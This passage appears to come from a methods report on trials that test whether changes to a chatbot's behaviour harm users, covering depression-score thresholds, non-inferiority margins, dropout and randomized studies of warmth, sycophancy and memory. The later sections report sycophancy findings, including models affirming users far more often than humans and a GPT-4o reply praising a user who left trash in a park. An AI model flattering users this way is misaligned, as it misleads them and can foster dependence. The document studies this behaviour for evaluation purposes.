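*Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference* (Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues, 2021) used data from 1,122 patients in two trials of depression treatments to estimate how far a patient's score had to fall for them to have a 50% chance of reporting feeling better. The average was 3.7 points on the PHQ-9 and 3.3 on the GAD-7. But people with very mild depression needed no change at all, and the most severely depressed needed a fall of 14 points. The researchers suspect that the questionnaires are not sensitive enough at the mild end, where most chatbot users are.

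The threshold also depends on the method used to estimate it. In one of the two trials, people who felt slightly better had improved by only about 2 points more than people who felt the same. Another study of primary care patients put the threshold between 1.7 and 2.4 points, depending on how ill the patients were.

These thresholds are for improvement, but a safety claim is about deterioration. Bauer-Staeb and colleagues published data that allow a rough check of the threshold for deterioration. At the three follow-ups in that trial, patients who felt slightly worse had done 1.1, 2.2 and 2.6 points worse than those who felt the same. A threshold of about 2 points therefore seems reasonable for harm as well.

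A 2-point change in one person's Patient Health Questionnaire score may be only measurement error. In *Minimal detectable change of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9, Patient Health Questionnaire-8*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) combined data from 42,548 people and estimated that a score must change by 5.7 points for us to be 95% confident that the change exceeds measurement error. England's public talking-therapy service uses a threshold of 6. But measurement error largely averages out across a group, so a trial can detect an average difference well below 5.7 points.

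### From a smallest difference to a safety claim

To claim that a new version does not harm users, a developer has to set a non-inferiority margin. The margin should be smaller than the smallest important difference, because many users would notice an average decline that large. Halving a 2-point difference gives a margin of 1 point.

No formula sets the margin, so the developer has to justify its choice. An average worsening of 1 point could come from one user in five getting worse by 5 points, enough to move from mild to moderate depression. A company with a billion users might reasonably choose a stricter margin. The developer should publish the margin before seeing the results, because afterward it could always pick one just wide enough to pass.

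Wang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 5.24 for the PHQ-9, so 1 point is 0.19 standard deviations. If the two versions are equally good, a trial needs about 430 people per group, by the sample-size formula, to have an 80% chance of ruling out a worsening of 1 point.

The table shows four hypothetical results. A positive difference means that people using the new version improved more than people using the old one.

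| People per group | Difference in PHQ-9 improvement (95% interval) | What the developer can claim |
|---|---|---|
| 430 | 1.2 (0.5 to 1.9) | The new version improves users' symptoms |
| 430 | 0.1 (−0.6 to 0.8) | The new version is not worse by 1 point or more |
| 60 | 0.1 (−1.8 to 2.0) | Neither improvement nor safety |
| 4,000 | −0.5 (−0.7 to −0.3) | The new version is slightly worse, but by less than the margin |

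A claim of improvement needs an interval entirely above zero, and a claim of no harm needs one entirely above −1. With 60 people per group, the developer could truthfully report "no significant difference" even though the data are compatible with users getting worse by nearly 2 points. With 4,000 per group, the new version passes the no-harm test even though it almost certainly makes people a little worse off, so the developer could accurately describe it as "less than 1 point worse" but not as "harmless."

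If a company had set a margin of 0.1 standard deviations in advance, the intervals from Kirk and colleagues would have been narrow enough for it to say that, by that standard, average symptoms over four weeks were no worse with the warm versions than with the cold ones.

Poor trials can make non-inferiority easier to show. If participants hardly use the chatbot or answer the questions carelessly, a harmful version will look much like a safe one. A developer should therefore check that the two groups experienced different behavior and include enough vulnerable people to detect any harm.

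### Claims that rest on several outcomes

One number can't summarize how a person is doing, so most trials measure several outcomes. As in A/B tests, testing more outcomes makes a false claim of benefit more likely. Researchers can reduce this risk by using a stricter significance threshold, naming one primary outcome in advance, or combining related measures.

Kirk and colleagues combined 23 questions about mental and social health into two scores. They set the weights using answers from before the trial, so the chatbots could not influence the weights. They also adjusted their tests to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. In a combined score, however, a fall in anxiety could hide a rise in depression.

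To show that a change doesn't worsen depression, anxiety, loneliness or dependence, a developer needs all four confidence intervals to clear their margins. It doesn't need a stricter significance threshold, because each additional outcome makes the claim harder to establish, but it does need more participants. If each test has 80% power and the outcomes are independent, a harmless change will pass all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Raising this to 80% takes about 95% power on each outcome and 62% more participants, or roughly 700 per group instead of 430. In practice, people who are depressed also tend to be anxious and lonely, so the increase would be somewhat smaller.

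### Behavior and records

Researchers can rely less on questionnaires by observing what people do. Kirk and colleagues, for example, recorded whether participants chose to spend time saying goodbye to the chatbot. With consent, a trial could also use phone logs to count calls to friends, or medical and employment records to count clinic visits and sick days.

These measures are harder to bias toward good results, but they relate only loosely to how people feel. In the primary care sample of Kroenke and colleagues, patients with severe depression reported 28 days in the past three months when symptoms had interfered with their usual activities, compared with 2.4 days for those with minimal symptoms. Across all patients, however, the correlation between PHQ-9 scores and these days was only 0.39. The correlation with doctor visits was 0.24, as people see doctors for many reasons.

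A trial needs many more people to detect an effect on doctor visits than on symptoms if the two are only weakly correlated. Suppose a behavior change affects symptoms by 0.2 standard deviations and affects doctor visits only through symptoms, in line with the correlation of 0.24. The effect on visits would be about 0.05 standard deviations, and detecting it would take about 6,800 people per group, compared with 393 for the effect on symptoms.

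Records can also be ambiguous. If a new version handles crises better, more of its users may see a doctor, as the developer wants. But the same rise could mean that more people are falling ill. Researchers also need symptom scores to tell which has happened.

### Recording harm

Trials should also count individual harms, which an average can hide. An adverse event is any harmful occurrence during a trial, such as a panic attack or a hospital admission, whether or not the treatment caused it. Staff should record every adverse event in both groups, because comparing the groups is a more reliable way to identify the cause than judging each case separately.

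How staff find out about these events affects how many they catch. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a "Report Harm" button in every conversation, which ended the session and alerted the researchers. Participants used it only for technical problems. This is mildly reassuring, but people can only report harm they recognize. Someone whose chatbot has encouraged them to cut off their family may be grateful for the advice and not report it. Staff would catch more by asking everyone the same questions on a fixed schedule, including whether they have quit a job, ended a relationship or sought emergency care.

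The PHQ-9 provides one such check because its last item is about thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead. Researchers who use it need someone to read the answers promptly and respond. The eight-item version omits this question, which removes both that duty and the check.

Trials should also report how many people deteriorated, for example by 6 points or more on the PHQ-9. This count means little without a comparison group because, if measurement errors follow a bell curve, about 2% of people whose depression has not changed will appear to have deteriorated that much. Comparing the counts also takes many participants, about 1,060 per group to detect a rise in deterioration from 5% to 8% of users.

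Many researchers don't look for harm systematically. Sohn and colleagues found that most randomized trials of mental health chatbots reported neither safety monitoring nor adverse events. In a broader review of 132 studies of language models in mental health, cited by Suhas BN and colleagues, Gaus and colleagues found that only 18% of the studies involving clients had a protocol for detecting acute risks such as self-harm. Only 16% screened the model's answers for harmful content, and most used measures of user experience as their main outcomes. Many of these studies were probably early product tests, for which a full safety protocol might seem excessive, but a developer cannot cite them as evidence of safety.

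## Attrition: people who stop answering or stop using the chatbot

Even a well-chosen questionnaire measures only the people who fill it in. If a chatbot makes some users worse off and those users stop answering, the trial will miss the harm.

Eysenbach observed in *The Law of Attrition* (2005) that in any trial of an online health program, a substantial share of participants leave or lose interest before the end. He distinguished dropout, when people stop answering the researchers' questions, from non-use, when they stop using the program. The two often occur together, since people who are bored with a program seldom want to answer questions about it, but they cause different problems. Dropout can leave researchers comparing groups that are no longer alike. Non-use alone keeps the groups alike but makes the program's effect look smaller, because many people assigned to the program hardly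 used it.

### How quickly people leave

Eysenbach's clearest example is MoodGYM, an early online course for depression with five modules. Of 19,607 members of the public who came across the website, 97 (0.5%) finished all five modules. In a trial where research assistants contacted the participants, 41 of 182 (22.5%) finished all five.

Researchers have since pooled dropout rates across trials of mental health apps. *Dropout rates in clinical trials of smartphone apps for depressive symptoms* (2020) reports an average of 26.2% across 18 trials, or 47.8% after correcting for trials that probably went unpublished. *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses* (Kraiss, Fiß and colleagues, 2026) covers 169 trials and reports average dropout of 28.0% in the app groups and 23.7% in the comparison groups after about six weeks.

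Liu and colleagues found somewhat lower rates in 79 trials of apps for depression and anxiety, according to HCPLive's *Mental Health Apps Gain High Uptake but Struggle With Adherence, Retention* (2025). Dropout averaged 18.6% at the end of treatment and 28.4% by later follow-ups, compared with about 17% in trials of face-to-face therapy. Results varied so much that researchers running a new trial could expect dropout at follow-up of anywhere from 3% to 84%.

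Liu and colleagues also estimated that people given an app were 49% more likely to drop out than people on a waitlist, although this too varied widely. They found no meaningful difference in dropout when the control group received a placebo app or another active treatment. The second finding is encouraging for behavior trials, because everyone in them gets a chatbot.

Ordinary users leave much faster than trial participants. *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps* (Baumel, Muench and colleagues, 2019) covers 93 popular Android apps, using data from 2017 and 2018. For the median app, 3.9% of new users opened it on the 15th day after installing it and 3.3% on the 30th. These figures leave out people who still used the app but didn't open it that day, so fewer people had quit than the figures suggest.

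People may use generative chatbots for longer. McAlister, Jewell and Huberty (2026), in *Real-World Engagement With a Generative AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support*, analyzed the logs of 5,082 paying subscribers to Mental, an app aimed mainly at men. They found that 69.4% came back after their first session, but people who have paid for an app are probably keener to use it than people who installed a free one.

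The paper also reports a more impressive figure, that 92.6% of sessions were followed by another session by the same person. Heavy users dominate this kind of average. If nine people try a chatbot once and a tenth uses it 91 times, 90 of the 100 sessions are followed by another, even though nine of the ten people never came back.

Many people who keep answering questions may still stop using the product. In *The Usage Effects, Effect Modifiers, and Experiences of a Web-Based App*, a study of an app for building healthy habits, 97.6% of the 382 people who completed the 90-day follow-up used the app in the first week, but only 29.1% did in the sixth and 19.9% in the thirteenth. A low dropout rate therefore doesn't show that people used the product. Researchers need to report both dropout and use, but only a quarter of the trials that Liu and colleagues reviewed reported whether people used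 the app as intended, according to Psychiatric News Alert's *Smartphone Apps for Anxiety, Depression Show High Uptake, Moderate Adherence* (2025).

### What payment changes

Recent trials that paid people to use or give up a chatbot kept most of their participants. The table compares three of them with the unpaid trial of the well-being chatbot Zenny.

| Trial | Payment | Share who finished |
|---|---|---|
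| Kirk and colleagues, 4 weeks | £12 an hour, plus bonuses for completing weeks | 89.7% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, 3 weeks | About $12 an hour, plus $10 for completing all 12 sessions | 84.3% of the chatbot groups, 90% of the group without a chatbot |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2 weeks | $22.25 for the surveys, plus $80 for two weeks without AI or $5.71 for one day | 80.0% |
| Foran, about 1 month | None | 43% |

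These trials differed in recruitment as well as payment. The three paid ones recruited through Prolific, a website whose members regularly take part in studies, while Foran mostly recruited through Facebook ads. The 2020 analysis of 18 trials found no difference in dropout between paid and unpaid assessments.

Whether the groups lose people at the same rate also matters. Kirk and colleagues found no difference between their groups. Ibrahim and colleagues reported no significant difference, but their test result (χ² = 2.05, p = 0.36) fits a comparison of three groups, so they probably compared only the three chatbot versions. The group without a chatbot lost fewer people, perhaps because it had only two surveys to complete. Unequal dropout is therefore less likely to distort the comparison between sycophantic and neutral versions than the comparison with no chatbot.

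Paying participants protects a comparison by keeping people who would otherwise leave, but it also makes their use of the chatbot less natural. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. Someone who found a cold version dull would probably have stopped using it outside the trial, but payment gave them a reason to continue. The trial therefore estimates the effects of warm and cold versions when people use them about equally often. If warmth also makes people use a chatbot more, a company that released the warm version could see larger effects, good or bad, than the trial found.

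A company could avoid much of this problem by paying people to answer questionnaires but not to use the chatbot. Participants would then be free to ignore the chatbot, and the researchers would still know how they were doing. Eysenbach warned that reminders to use a product have the same drawback as paying people to use it, so the company should send participants only the reminders that its ordinary users get.

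### Keeping non-users in the analysis

In an intention-to-treat analysis, researchers count all participants in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever they did afterward. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 263 people in the group told to avoid AI for two weeks completed the final survey, but 49 of them had not fully complied. Removing these 49 would leave people who could manage two weeks without AI, while almost anyone in the other group could manage one day. The two groups could then differ in self-control, free time or how much they needed AI at work.

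As in an A/B test, including non-users dilutes the average effect. If the chatbot has no effect on people who don't use it:

**effect of assignment = share who use the chatbot × average effect on those who use it**

If 40% of a group uses the chatbot and it changes their scores by 0.2 standard deviations, the effect of assignment is 0.08. Detecting an effect of 0.08 takes about 2,450 people per group under the sample-size formula, compared with 393 for an effect of 0.2.

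A company often needs the smaller number, since many of its own users will also open the chatbot once and forget about it. But that number can be misleading as evidence of safety, because an average can be small even when the heaviest users are seriously harmed. Eysenbach made a similar point about benefits, arguing that intention-to-treat results understate how much a program helps the people who keep using it.

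Researchers can't fix this by picking out the heavy users afterward. Foran found that people who talked to Zenny on more days had larger gains in well-being. The conversations may have helped, but people who were already recovering may also have had more energy to talk.

Eysenbach suggested a "run-in and withdrawal" design for programs that many people abandon early and a few use for a long time. In a behavior trial, everyone could use the current version for a month, and the researchers would then randomly assign those still using it to either the current version or the new one. Early quitters leave before the assignment, so their departure cannot make the groups unequal. However, the result applies only to people who stayed with the current version. If that version is flattering, people who dislike flattery may already have left.

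### Assumptions about missing answers

An intention-to-treat analysis needs an outcome for everyone, including people who never answered the final survey. Foran analyzed all 1,345 participants this way, although 769 had no final score, so the analysis had to rely on an assumption about their missing answers.

If answers are missing completely at random, as if a computer had deleted some of them by accident, researchers can ignore the missing people and lose only precision. This is the simplest assumption, but it is often false in mental health research. In *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, a trial with 285 participants, people missing at the one-month follow-up had an average starting score of 9.57 on the PHQ-9 depression scale, compared with 7.03 for those who stayed. They had also been more anxious at the start, and more of them came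 from the chatbot group. *Effectiveness and Lessons Learned From an Occupational E-Mental Health Intervention* also reports higher baseline depression, anxiety and stress among people who dropped out of a workplace program.

A weaker assumption, confusingly called missing at random, allows dropout to depend on anything the researchers have recorded. It requires that among people with the same recorded history, those who answer and those who don't have similar outcomes on average. For example, depressed people can be more likely to leave, as long as those who leave fare about as well as those who stay with the same earlier scores. Ibrahim and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both made this assumption and used full-information maximum likelihood, which fits a statistical model to every answer people gave, including the early answers of people who later dropped out.

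Another method is to give more weight to people who resemble those who are missing. Suppose a group contains 100 mildly lonely people, who would score 2 on a loneliness scale, and 100 very lonely people, who would score 3. The true average is 2.5. If 80 of the mildly lonely and 50 of the very lonely answer, the average answer is 2.38, which makes the group look less lonely than it is. Each person's weight is one divided by the probability that someone like them answers:

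**weights: 1 / 0.80 = 1.25 and 1 / 0.50 = 2**

The 80 people now count as 100 and the 50 also count as 100, so the average returns to 2.5. This works only if the very lonely people who answered are typical of all the very lonely people.

Suppose instead that someone feels fine in the second week, falls out with a friend in the third because of the chatbot's advice, and stops answering. Nothing in their earlier answers distinguishes them from people who stayed and did well. Answers like theirs are missing not at random, and neither method corrects for that. More frequent surveys are more likely to record the decline before the person leaves.

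Researchers cannot tell from the data which assumption is right, because checking it would require the missing answers. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, a review of chatbot trials, rated trials with about 10% missing data as low risk because a statistical test had "confirmed" that the data were missing completely at random. The test can find patterns in the recorded data, but it cannot examine the missing scores, and failing to find a pattern does not prove that there is none. Similarly, Foran found that people who answered the final survey had started with almost the same well-being as those who didn't (43.3 and 43.1 out of 100). The similar starting scores are reassuring, but they do not show how the people who left fared afterward.

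Researchers can instead ask how wrong the assumption would have to be to change their conclusion. When both groups lose the same share of people:

**error in the estimate = share missing × error in the assumed effect among missing people**

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, about 10% of people were missing. If warmth had made them worse off by half a standard deviation more than the analysis assumed, the overall estimate would be wrong by 0.05 standard deviations. With Foran's 57% missing, the same mistake would make it wrong by 0.29. Zenny appeared non-inferior to the wellness websites by a margin of 0.2, but it would no longer meet that margin if the missing people had done worse with Zenny, relative to the websites, by just 0.12 standard deviations more than the analysis assumed.

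Equal dropout rates don't remove this uncertainty, because the two versions can lose different kinds of people. A blunt version might lose people it annoys, and a flattering one might lose people whose lives are getting worse.

A trial that reports an intention-to-treat analysis can therefore still be biased by dropout. Kraiss and colleagues found that 67% of the 169 app trials reported following intention-to-treat principles, but they rated only 47% as having a low risk of bias from dropout.

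### How far unequal dropout could move a result

Dropout was more uneven in the deactivation trial by Zhao and colleagues. The final survey was completed by 85.9% of the group that gave up AI for two weeks and 74.3% of the group that gave it up for one day. The researchers had chosen a one-day control partly to reduce unequal dropout. The two-week group was offered a bonus of $80 and the one-day group $5.71, which probably explains much of the gap.

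Bounds show the most that such a gap could matter. Assume that anyone who would have answered in the one-day group would also have answered in the two-week group. The two-week group then contains some extra people who answered only because of the group they were in. Their share of those who answered is:

**1 − 74.3 / 85.9 ≈ 13.5%**

That is about 36 of the 263 people. Nobody knows which 36, so the method removes the most extreme scores, first from one end and then from the other. If scores follow a bell curve, removing the top or bottom 13.5% moves the average by 0.217 / 0.865, or about 0.25 standard deviations. (The first number is the height of the standard bell curve at the cutoff, and the second is the share of people who remain.)

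The reported reduction in loneliness was 0.10. If the extra people were the least lonely in their group, removing them would turn this into an increase of 0.15. If they were the loneliest, the reduction would grow to 0.35. Dropout could therefore reverse the result, even before allowing for chance.

This calculation is only illustrative, because it treats the reported 0.10, which comes from a model of several surveys, as the final difference and ignores people's baseline scores. Using baseline scores would narrow the range, because people who start out lonely usually remain so. If baseline and final scores were correlated at 0.8, the average could move by up to 0.15 instead of 0.25. The correlation would have to be at least about 0.92 for the range to exclude zero.

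Zhao and colleagues report that weighting for unequal dropout gave estimates similar in size and direction to their main results. This is good evidence that the effect did not come from recorded differences between the people who stayed and those who left. The bounds also allow for unrecorded differences.

The worst case is also unlikely. To cancel the effect, the 36 extra people would have to be about 0.74 standard deviations less lonely than the rest of their group. People who drop out of mental health studies tend to be worse off than those who stay, so people who stayed only for the money might well be lonelier than the others, and the true reduction in loneliness would then be larger than 0.10. But some people may have left because two weeks without AI was too hard, which would break the assumption behind the bounds. The finding is more likely right than wrong, but it is less secure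 than a reader would assume from its p-value of 0.03.

Behavior trials can avoid this imbalance more easily, since people in every group can have the same tasks, reminders and pay. Even then, dropout makes it hard to rule out uncommon harms. Suppose 10% of each group is missing, and 5% of those who answer in each group have become seriously worse. If everyone missing from the new version's group had also become seriously worse, and nobody missing from the old version's group had, the true rates would be 14.5% for the new version and 4.5% for the old. To narrow this range, the researchers could choose a random sample of the missing people and try to reach them by phone or with extra pay. If nearly all of the sample responded, their answers would show whether the missing people resemble the rest.

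### Comparing only the users who stay

Companies can run into the same problem in an A/B test, even if everyone they survey answers. Suppose a company randomly assigns 20,000 people to the current version of its chatbot or to a blunter one. After a month, it surveys everyone still using the product. In the table, neither version changes anyone's loneliness, but the blunter one drives away more of the lonely users.

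| | Assigned to each version | Still using the current version | Still using the blunter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely users (score of 3) | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| Other users (score of 2) | 8,000 | 7,200 | 7,200 |
| Average score | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.12 |

The remaining users of the blunter version look less lonely by 0.08 points, or about 0.2 standard deviations. The company could announce that bluntness reduces loneliness, when it only made lonely people leave. Although the original groups were random, the version influenced who stayed, so the remaining groups were no longer random. Conversely, if a version supports people in distress so well that more of them stay, its remaining users will look worse off.

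Without a control group, the problem is harder to notice. In *Improving Mental Health and Well-Being Through the Paradym App*, 787 of 3,237 users (24%) came back to repeat the questionnaires, and on average they had improved in depression, anxiety, life satisfaction and well-being. The other 76% may have left because the app was not helping them, and those who returned might have improved without it.

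Satisfaction ratings have a similar bias. Users of the Mental app gave their sessions an average of 4.5 stars out of 5 but rated only 58% of them. The 1,554 people who never returned after their first session could contribute at most one rating each, while people who liked the app and kept using it could contribute many.

The company can keep the comparison random by surveying people who have left as well as those who stayed, and analyzing everyone by the version they were originally assigned. It should also report how many people left each version, broken down by how they were doing before the test. In the example, the company would report that the blunter version lost half of its lonely users and the current version lost a tenth. Whether that is bad depends on where those users went. Some may have turned to friends and others to a more flattering chatbot, so the company would have to ask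 them.

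## Trials that randomize how the model behaves

Several trials published in 2025 and 2026 varied how warm the chatbot's replies were, how readily it agreed with users and how much information it had about them. These trials are the most direct evidence on whether a behavior change leaves users better or worse off.

### Changing one behavior and checking the change

Fang and colleagues, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, gave ChatGPT's voice mode two personalities by rewriting its system prompt, which is the simplest way to change a chatbot's behavior. One group spoke with a version instructed to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating," and another with a version instructed to be "formal, composed, and efficient." A third group typed to ordinary ChatGPT. The researchers also randomized the topic, giving people daily conversation prompts on personal or impersonal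 matters or letting them choose what to discuss. The 981 people in the analysis had agreed to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for four weeks.

An automated judge found empathy in 43% of the engaging voice's messages, 29% of the neutral voice's, and 47% of the typed replies. It also found that the engaging voice missed signs that the user was uncomfortable or needed space in 14% of messages, compared with 3% for text. Switching from text to voice therefore changed what the chatbot said as well as how people heard it, so only the comparison between the two voices isolates the effect of personality.

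Users can often undo a system prompt by asking the chatbot to behave differently. Kirk and colleagues avoided this by altering the model's internal calculations. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers used thousands of paired replies, one friendly and one detached, to find a steering vector, a list of numbers that makes friendly replies more likely when added to the activations at one layer:

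**new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector**

The researchers set λ, the steering strength, to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Positive values made the open model Llama 3.1 70B joke, express emotions and show an interest in the user as a friend would. Negative values made it formal and impersonal. In simulated conversations at slightly stronger settings, a user's request for a different style shifted the steered model by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, but shifted models that were following a prompt by 3.9 to 4.5 points.

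Before the trial, 297 people rated conversations at different settings of λ. The chatbot seemed steadily warmer as λ rose, and its replies stayed about as coherent. Sycophancy on benchmark tests also rose, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. The trial therefore measured the effect of a chatbot that was both warmer and more sycophantic.

Ibrahim and colleagues wanted to test agreement alone. Ordinary models already lean toward agreeing with people, so GPT-4o without special instructions would not have been neutral. For the neutral version, the researchers used a second call to the model to remove any validating language from each draft reply. For the challenging version, the conversation included a hidden exchange in which the user asked the model to point out contradictions and flaws in reasoning. The versions differed as intended on benchmarks, in an automated judge's assessments and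 in participants' ratings.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) also studied agreement, but over a single interaction. They first found that 11 leading models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than humans did. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one case in which someone asked whether it was okay to have left trash hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply on Reddit said that visitors should take their trash home, while GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

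The effect of memory is harder to isolate. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, asked people to discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot received summaries of the person's earlier sessions, another a profile based on a questionnaire, and a third no personal information. People rated the first two versions as much more personalized than the third (d = 0.67 and 0.79).

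One result suggests that these versions differed in more than memory. In the first session, the chatbot had no earlier sessions to remember. Yet afterward, people with the memory version were 0.34 points less inclined to take its advice than the control group (95% interval 0.12 to 0.56). Akbulut and colleagues suggest the cause may be the instructions for personalizing replies, which only the personalized versions received.

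A company can also replace the system that writes the replies. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (2025), by Campellone, Flom and colleagues, compared two versions of the mental health chatbot Woebot that offered the same exercises. A language model wrote the replies in one version, and the other followed fixed rules. Participants did not know which version they had, and 66% of the generative group guessed correctly, compared with 34% of the rules-based group. If they had only two answers to choose from, about two-thirds of each group guessed that they had the generative version, so the blinding worked.

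| Trial | What differed between groups | People | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmth, at five strengths | 2,028 | 4 weeks |
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, the voice's personality, and topic | 981 | 4 weeks |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Agreement with the user; one group had no chatbot | 1,364 | 3 weeks |
| Campellone and colleagues | Generated or rule-based replies | 160 | 2 weeks |
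| Akbulut and colleagues | Personal information available to the chatbot | 992 | 5 days |
| Cheng and colleagues | Agreement with the user | 2,405 in three experiments | One interaction |

### Whether the appeal lasts

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale after the first session. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points in total, and ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19, or nearly 4 in total, so the two changes contributed about equally. A company that tested the versions for one day would have overestimated the warm versions' lead a month later by a factor of nearly three.

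Engagement peaked at the moderately warm setting of 0.5 and was lower at 1. An A/B test that compared only a cold version with a very warm one would have missed this peak.

The appeal of sycophancy lasted longer. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people given the sycophantic version felt more understood by the model than people given the neutral version did, and the gap widened over the three weeks, although neither version remembered earlier conversations. A longer A/B test can therefore correct a company's view of some behaviors, but three weeks would not have been enough to make sycophancy look less attractive.

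Giving the chatbot memory made little difference to how close people felt to it. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, closeness grew with each session in every group. Average closeness scores were about 4.2, and the memory version scored 0.03 points higher than the control version (−0.23 to 0.28). Kirk and colleagues also randomized memory and found no effect on how engaging or likeable people found the chatbot.

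### Attachment and the goodbye test

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm versions made people more attached. People who talked with them were sadder when the week's conversations ended, and they felt better understood, by 10.3 points out of 100. They also rated themselves 5.8 points (3.2 to 8.5) more likely to seek AI companionship in the future. In a separate experiment, a single conversation had no significant effect on this intention a month later.

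Attachment and enjoyment moved in different directions. Participants' sadness at parting from the chatbot rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and faster with warmer versions, while their feelings of being understood declined. Most of the rise came in the final week, when they were about to lose the chatbot, so some of it may be a reaction to the end of the study, which ordinary users would not face.

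Since people may exaggerate their feelings on a questionnaire, Kirk and colleagues also tested whether participants would spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot. At the end of the month, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye or finish immediately for the same pay. The 44% who chose to say goodbye had reported much more sadness at parting than those who finished immediately (65.6 points against 35.9), which suggests that the test captured some real attachment.

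Goodbyes were most common with moderately warm versions, but they were also fairly common with the coldest one. The researchers found no significant difference between the warm versions as a group and the cold ones (p = 0.39). People may have had other reasons for saying goodbye, such as politeness or curiosity. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative afterward, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

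Kirk and colleagues found that the odds of people saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. The odds ratio of 2.02 implies a rise from about 28% to 44%, so their report that people were twice as likely to say goodbye overstates the increase. The two groups came from separate studies, and people were not randomly assigned between them, so the comparison is only suggestive.

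#### One more person in 23

Kirk and colleagues estimated that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show signs of becoming dependent. They fitted one trend line to each person's ratings of how much they enjoyed the chatbot, and another to their weekly sadness at parting. They classified people as showing signs of dependency if their enjoyment fell while their sadness rose. This applied to 23.0% of participants. The published odds ratio of 1.28 implies shares of about 25.2% with warm versions and 20.8% with cold ones:

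**number needed to harm = 1 / (0.252 − 0.208) ≈ 23**

This estimate is fragile. The p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test, which can detect only an increase. A two-sided test would give about 0.05, with a 95% interval from almost no increase to one more person in 12.

The definition also favors the cold versions. It uses only the direction of each trend, so a tiny decline in enjoyment counts as much as a large one. Enjoyment of the warm versions started high and tended to fall, while enjoyment of the cold versions started low and tended to rise. This made people with warm versions more likely to meet the enjoyment criterion, even though on average they still found their chatbot more engaging at the end than people with cold versions did. Sadness rose in every group, which made the sadness criterion easy to meet.

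When the researchers compared people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version to people who discussed politics with a cold one, they estimated one more case for every 11 people (p = 0.002). The statistical evidence is stronger here, but this comparison uses the same definition of a case, and the groups differed in topic as well as warmth. These figures are a good reason to run a longer trial with a proper measure of dependence, but they aren't a sound basis for predicting how many of a company's users will become dependent.

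### Effects on health and relationships

#### When finding no effect is informative

There was no difference in emotional health between the warm and cold versions (0.00 standard deviations, −0.05 to 0.05), but this is informative only if the trial could have detected an effect.

This trial could have detected quite a small effect. About 730 people on each side finished, which would normally give an interval of roughly ±0.10. Adjusting for people's starting scores cut its width by about half, which would otherwise have required four times as many people. Participants also noticed the difference between the versions, placing the warm ones 14.5 points closer to friend on a 100-point scale from tool to friend. The same questionnaires also detected an effect of the topic. People who discussed emotional topics for a month ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed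 politics, by 0.06 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.11).

The result does not rule out harm to a minority. If a warm version left 5% of people worse off by one standard deviation and did not affect anyone else, the average would fall by 0.05 standard deviations, which is just inside the interval.

The Woebot trial also found little difference between its groups, but that result is much less informative. Satisfaction averaged 23.5 with the generative version and 24.0 with the rule-based one. With about 80 people per group, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.4 standard deviations worse to 0.2 better for the generative version. Campellone and colleagues, who all worked for Woebot Health, did not design the trial to detect differences between groups and did not measure symptoms. Their strongest result was that users confirmed the generative version had understood their problem 98% of the time,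 compared with 69% for the rule-based one.

The company also checked all 2,207 generated replies against its safety rules and found no violations. One reply that passed told a user with a hangover that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories." The rules prohibited diagnosis, medical advice, offensive language and off-topic answers, but not favorable remarks about heavy drinking.

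#### Voice and loneliness

Fang and colleagues reported that, at average levels of use, people in both voice groups were less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. These findings are weaker than they appear, because the regression seems to have counted each person five times. It should have used one final score per person, but its table lists 4,896 degrees of freedom for 981 people. That is exactly the number left after subtracting the nine estimated coefficients from 4,905, the total for five weekly records per person. Counting everyone five times would make the standard errors too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. With larger standard errors, the differences in loneliness are no longer significant. The engaging voice group is still significantly less dependent than the text group, by 0.11 points on a five-point scale (confidence interval about 0.03 to 0.20).

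However, that figure is adjusted for how long people used the chatbot, and the voice itself affected how long they used it. They spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. People who talked longer were also more dependent, so the adjustment makes the voice look better than it was. In a regression like this one, the two differences have a simple relationship:

**unadjusted difference = adjusted difference + slope for usage × difference in usage**

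The slope was 0.106 points per standard deviation of usage. The paper's comparison of usage times implies that the two groups' usage differed by about 0.68 standard deviations. The unadjusted difference is therefore about −0.114 + 0.106 × 0.68, or −0.04 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A company would see this effect if it switched users from text to the engaging voice and let them talk as long as they liked.

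A second analysis in the paper used all the weekly scores and correctly treated them as repeated measurements of the same people. It found no significant effect of voice or topic on loneliness, socializing, dependence or problematic use. For loneliness, the difference between the engaging voice and text was −0.02 points on a four-point scale, with an interval of roughly −0.06 to 0.02.

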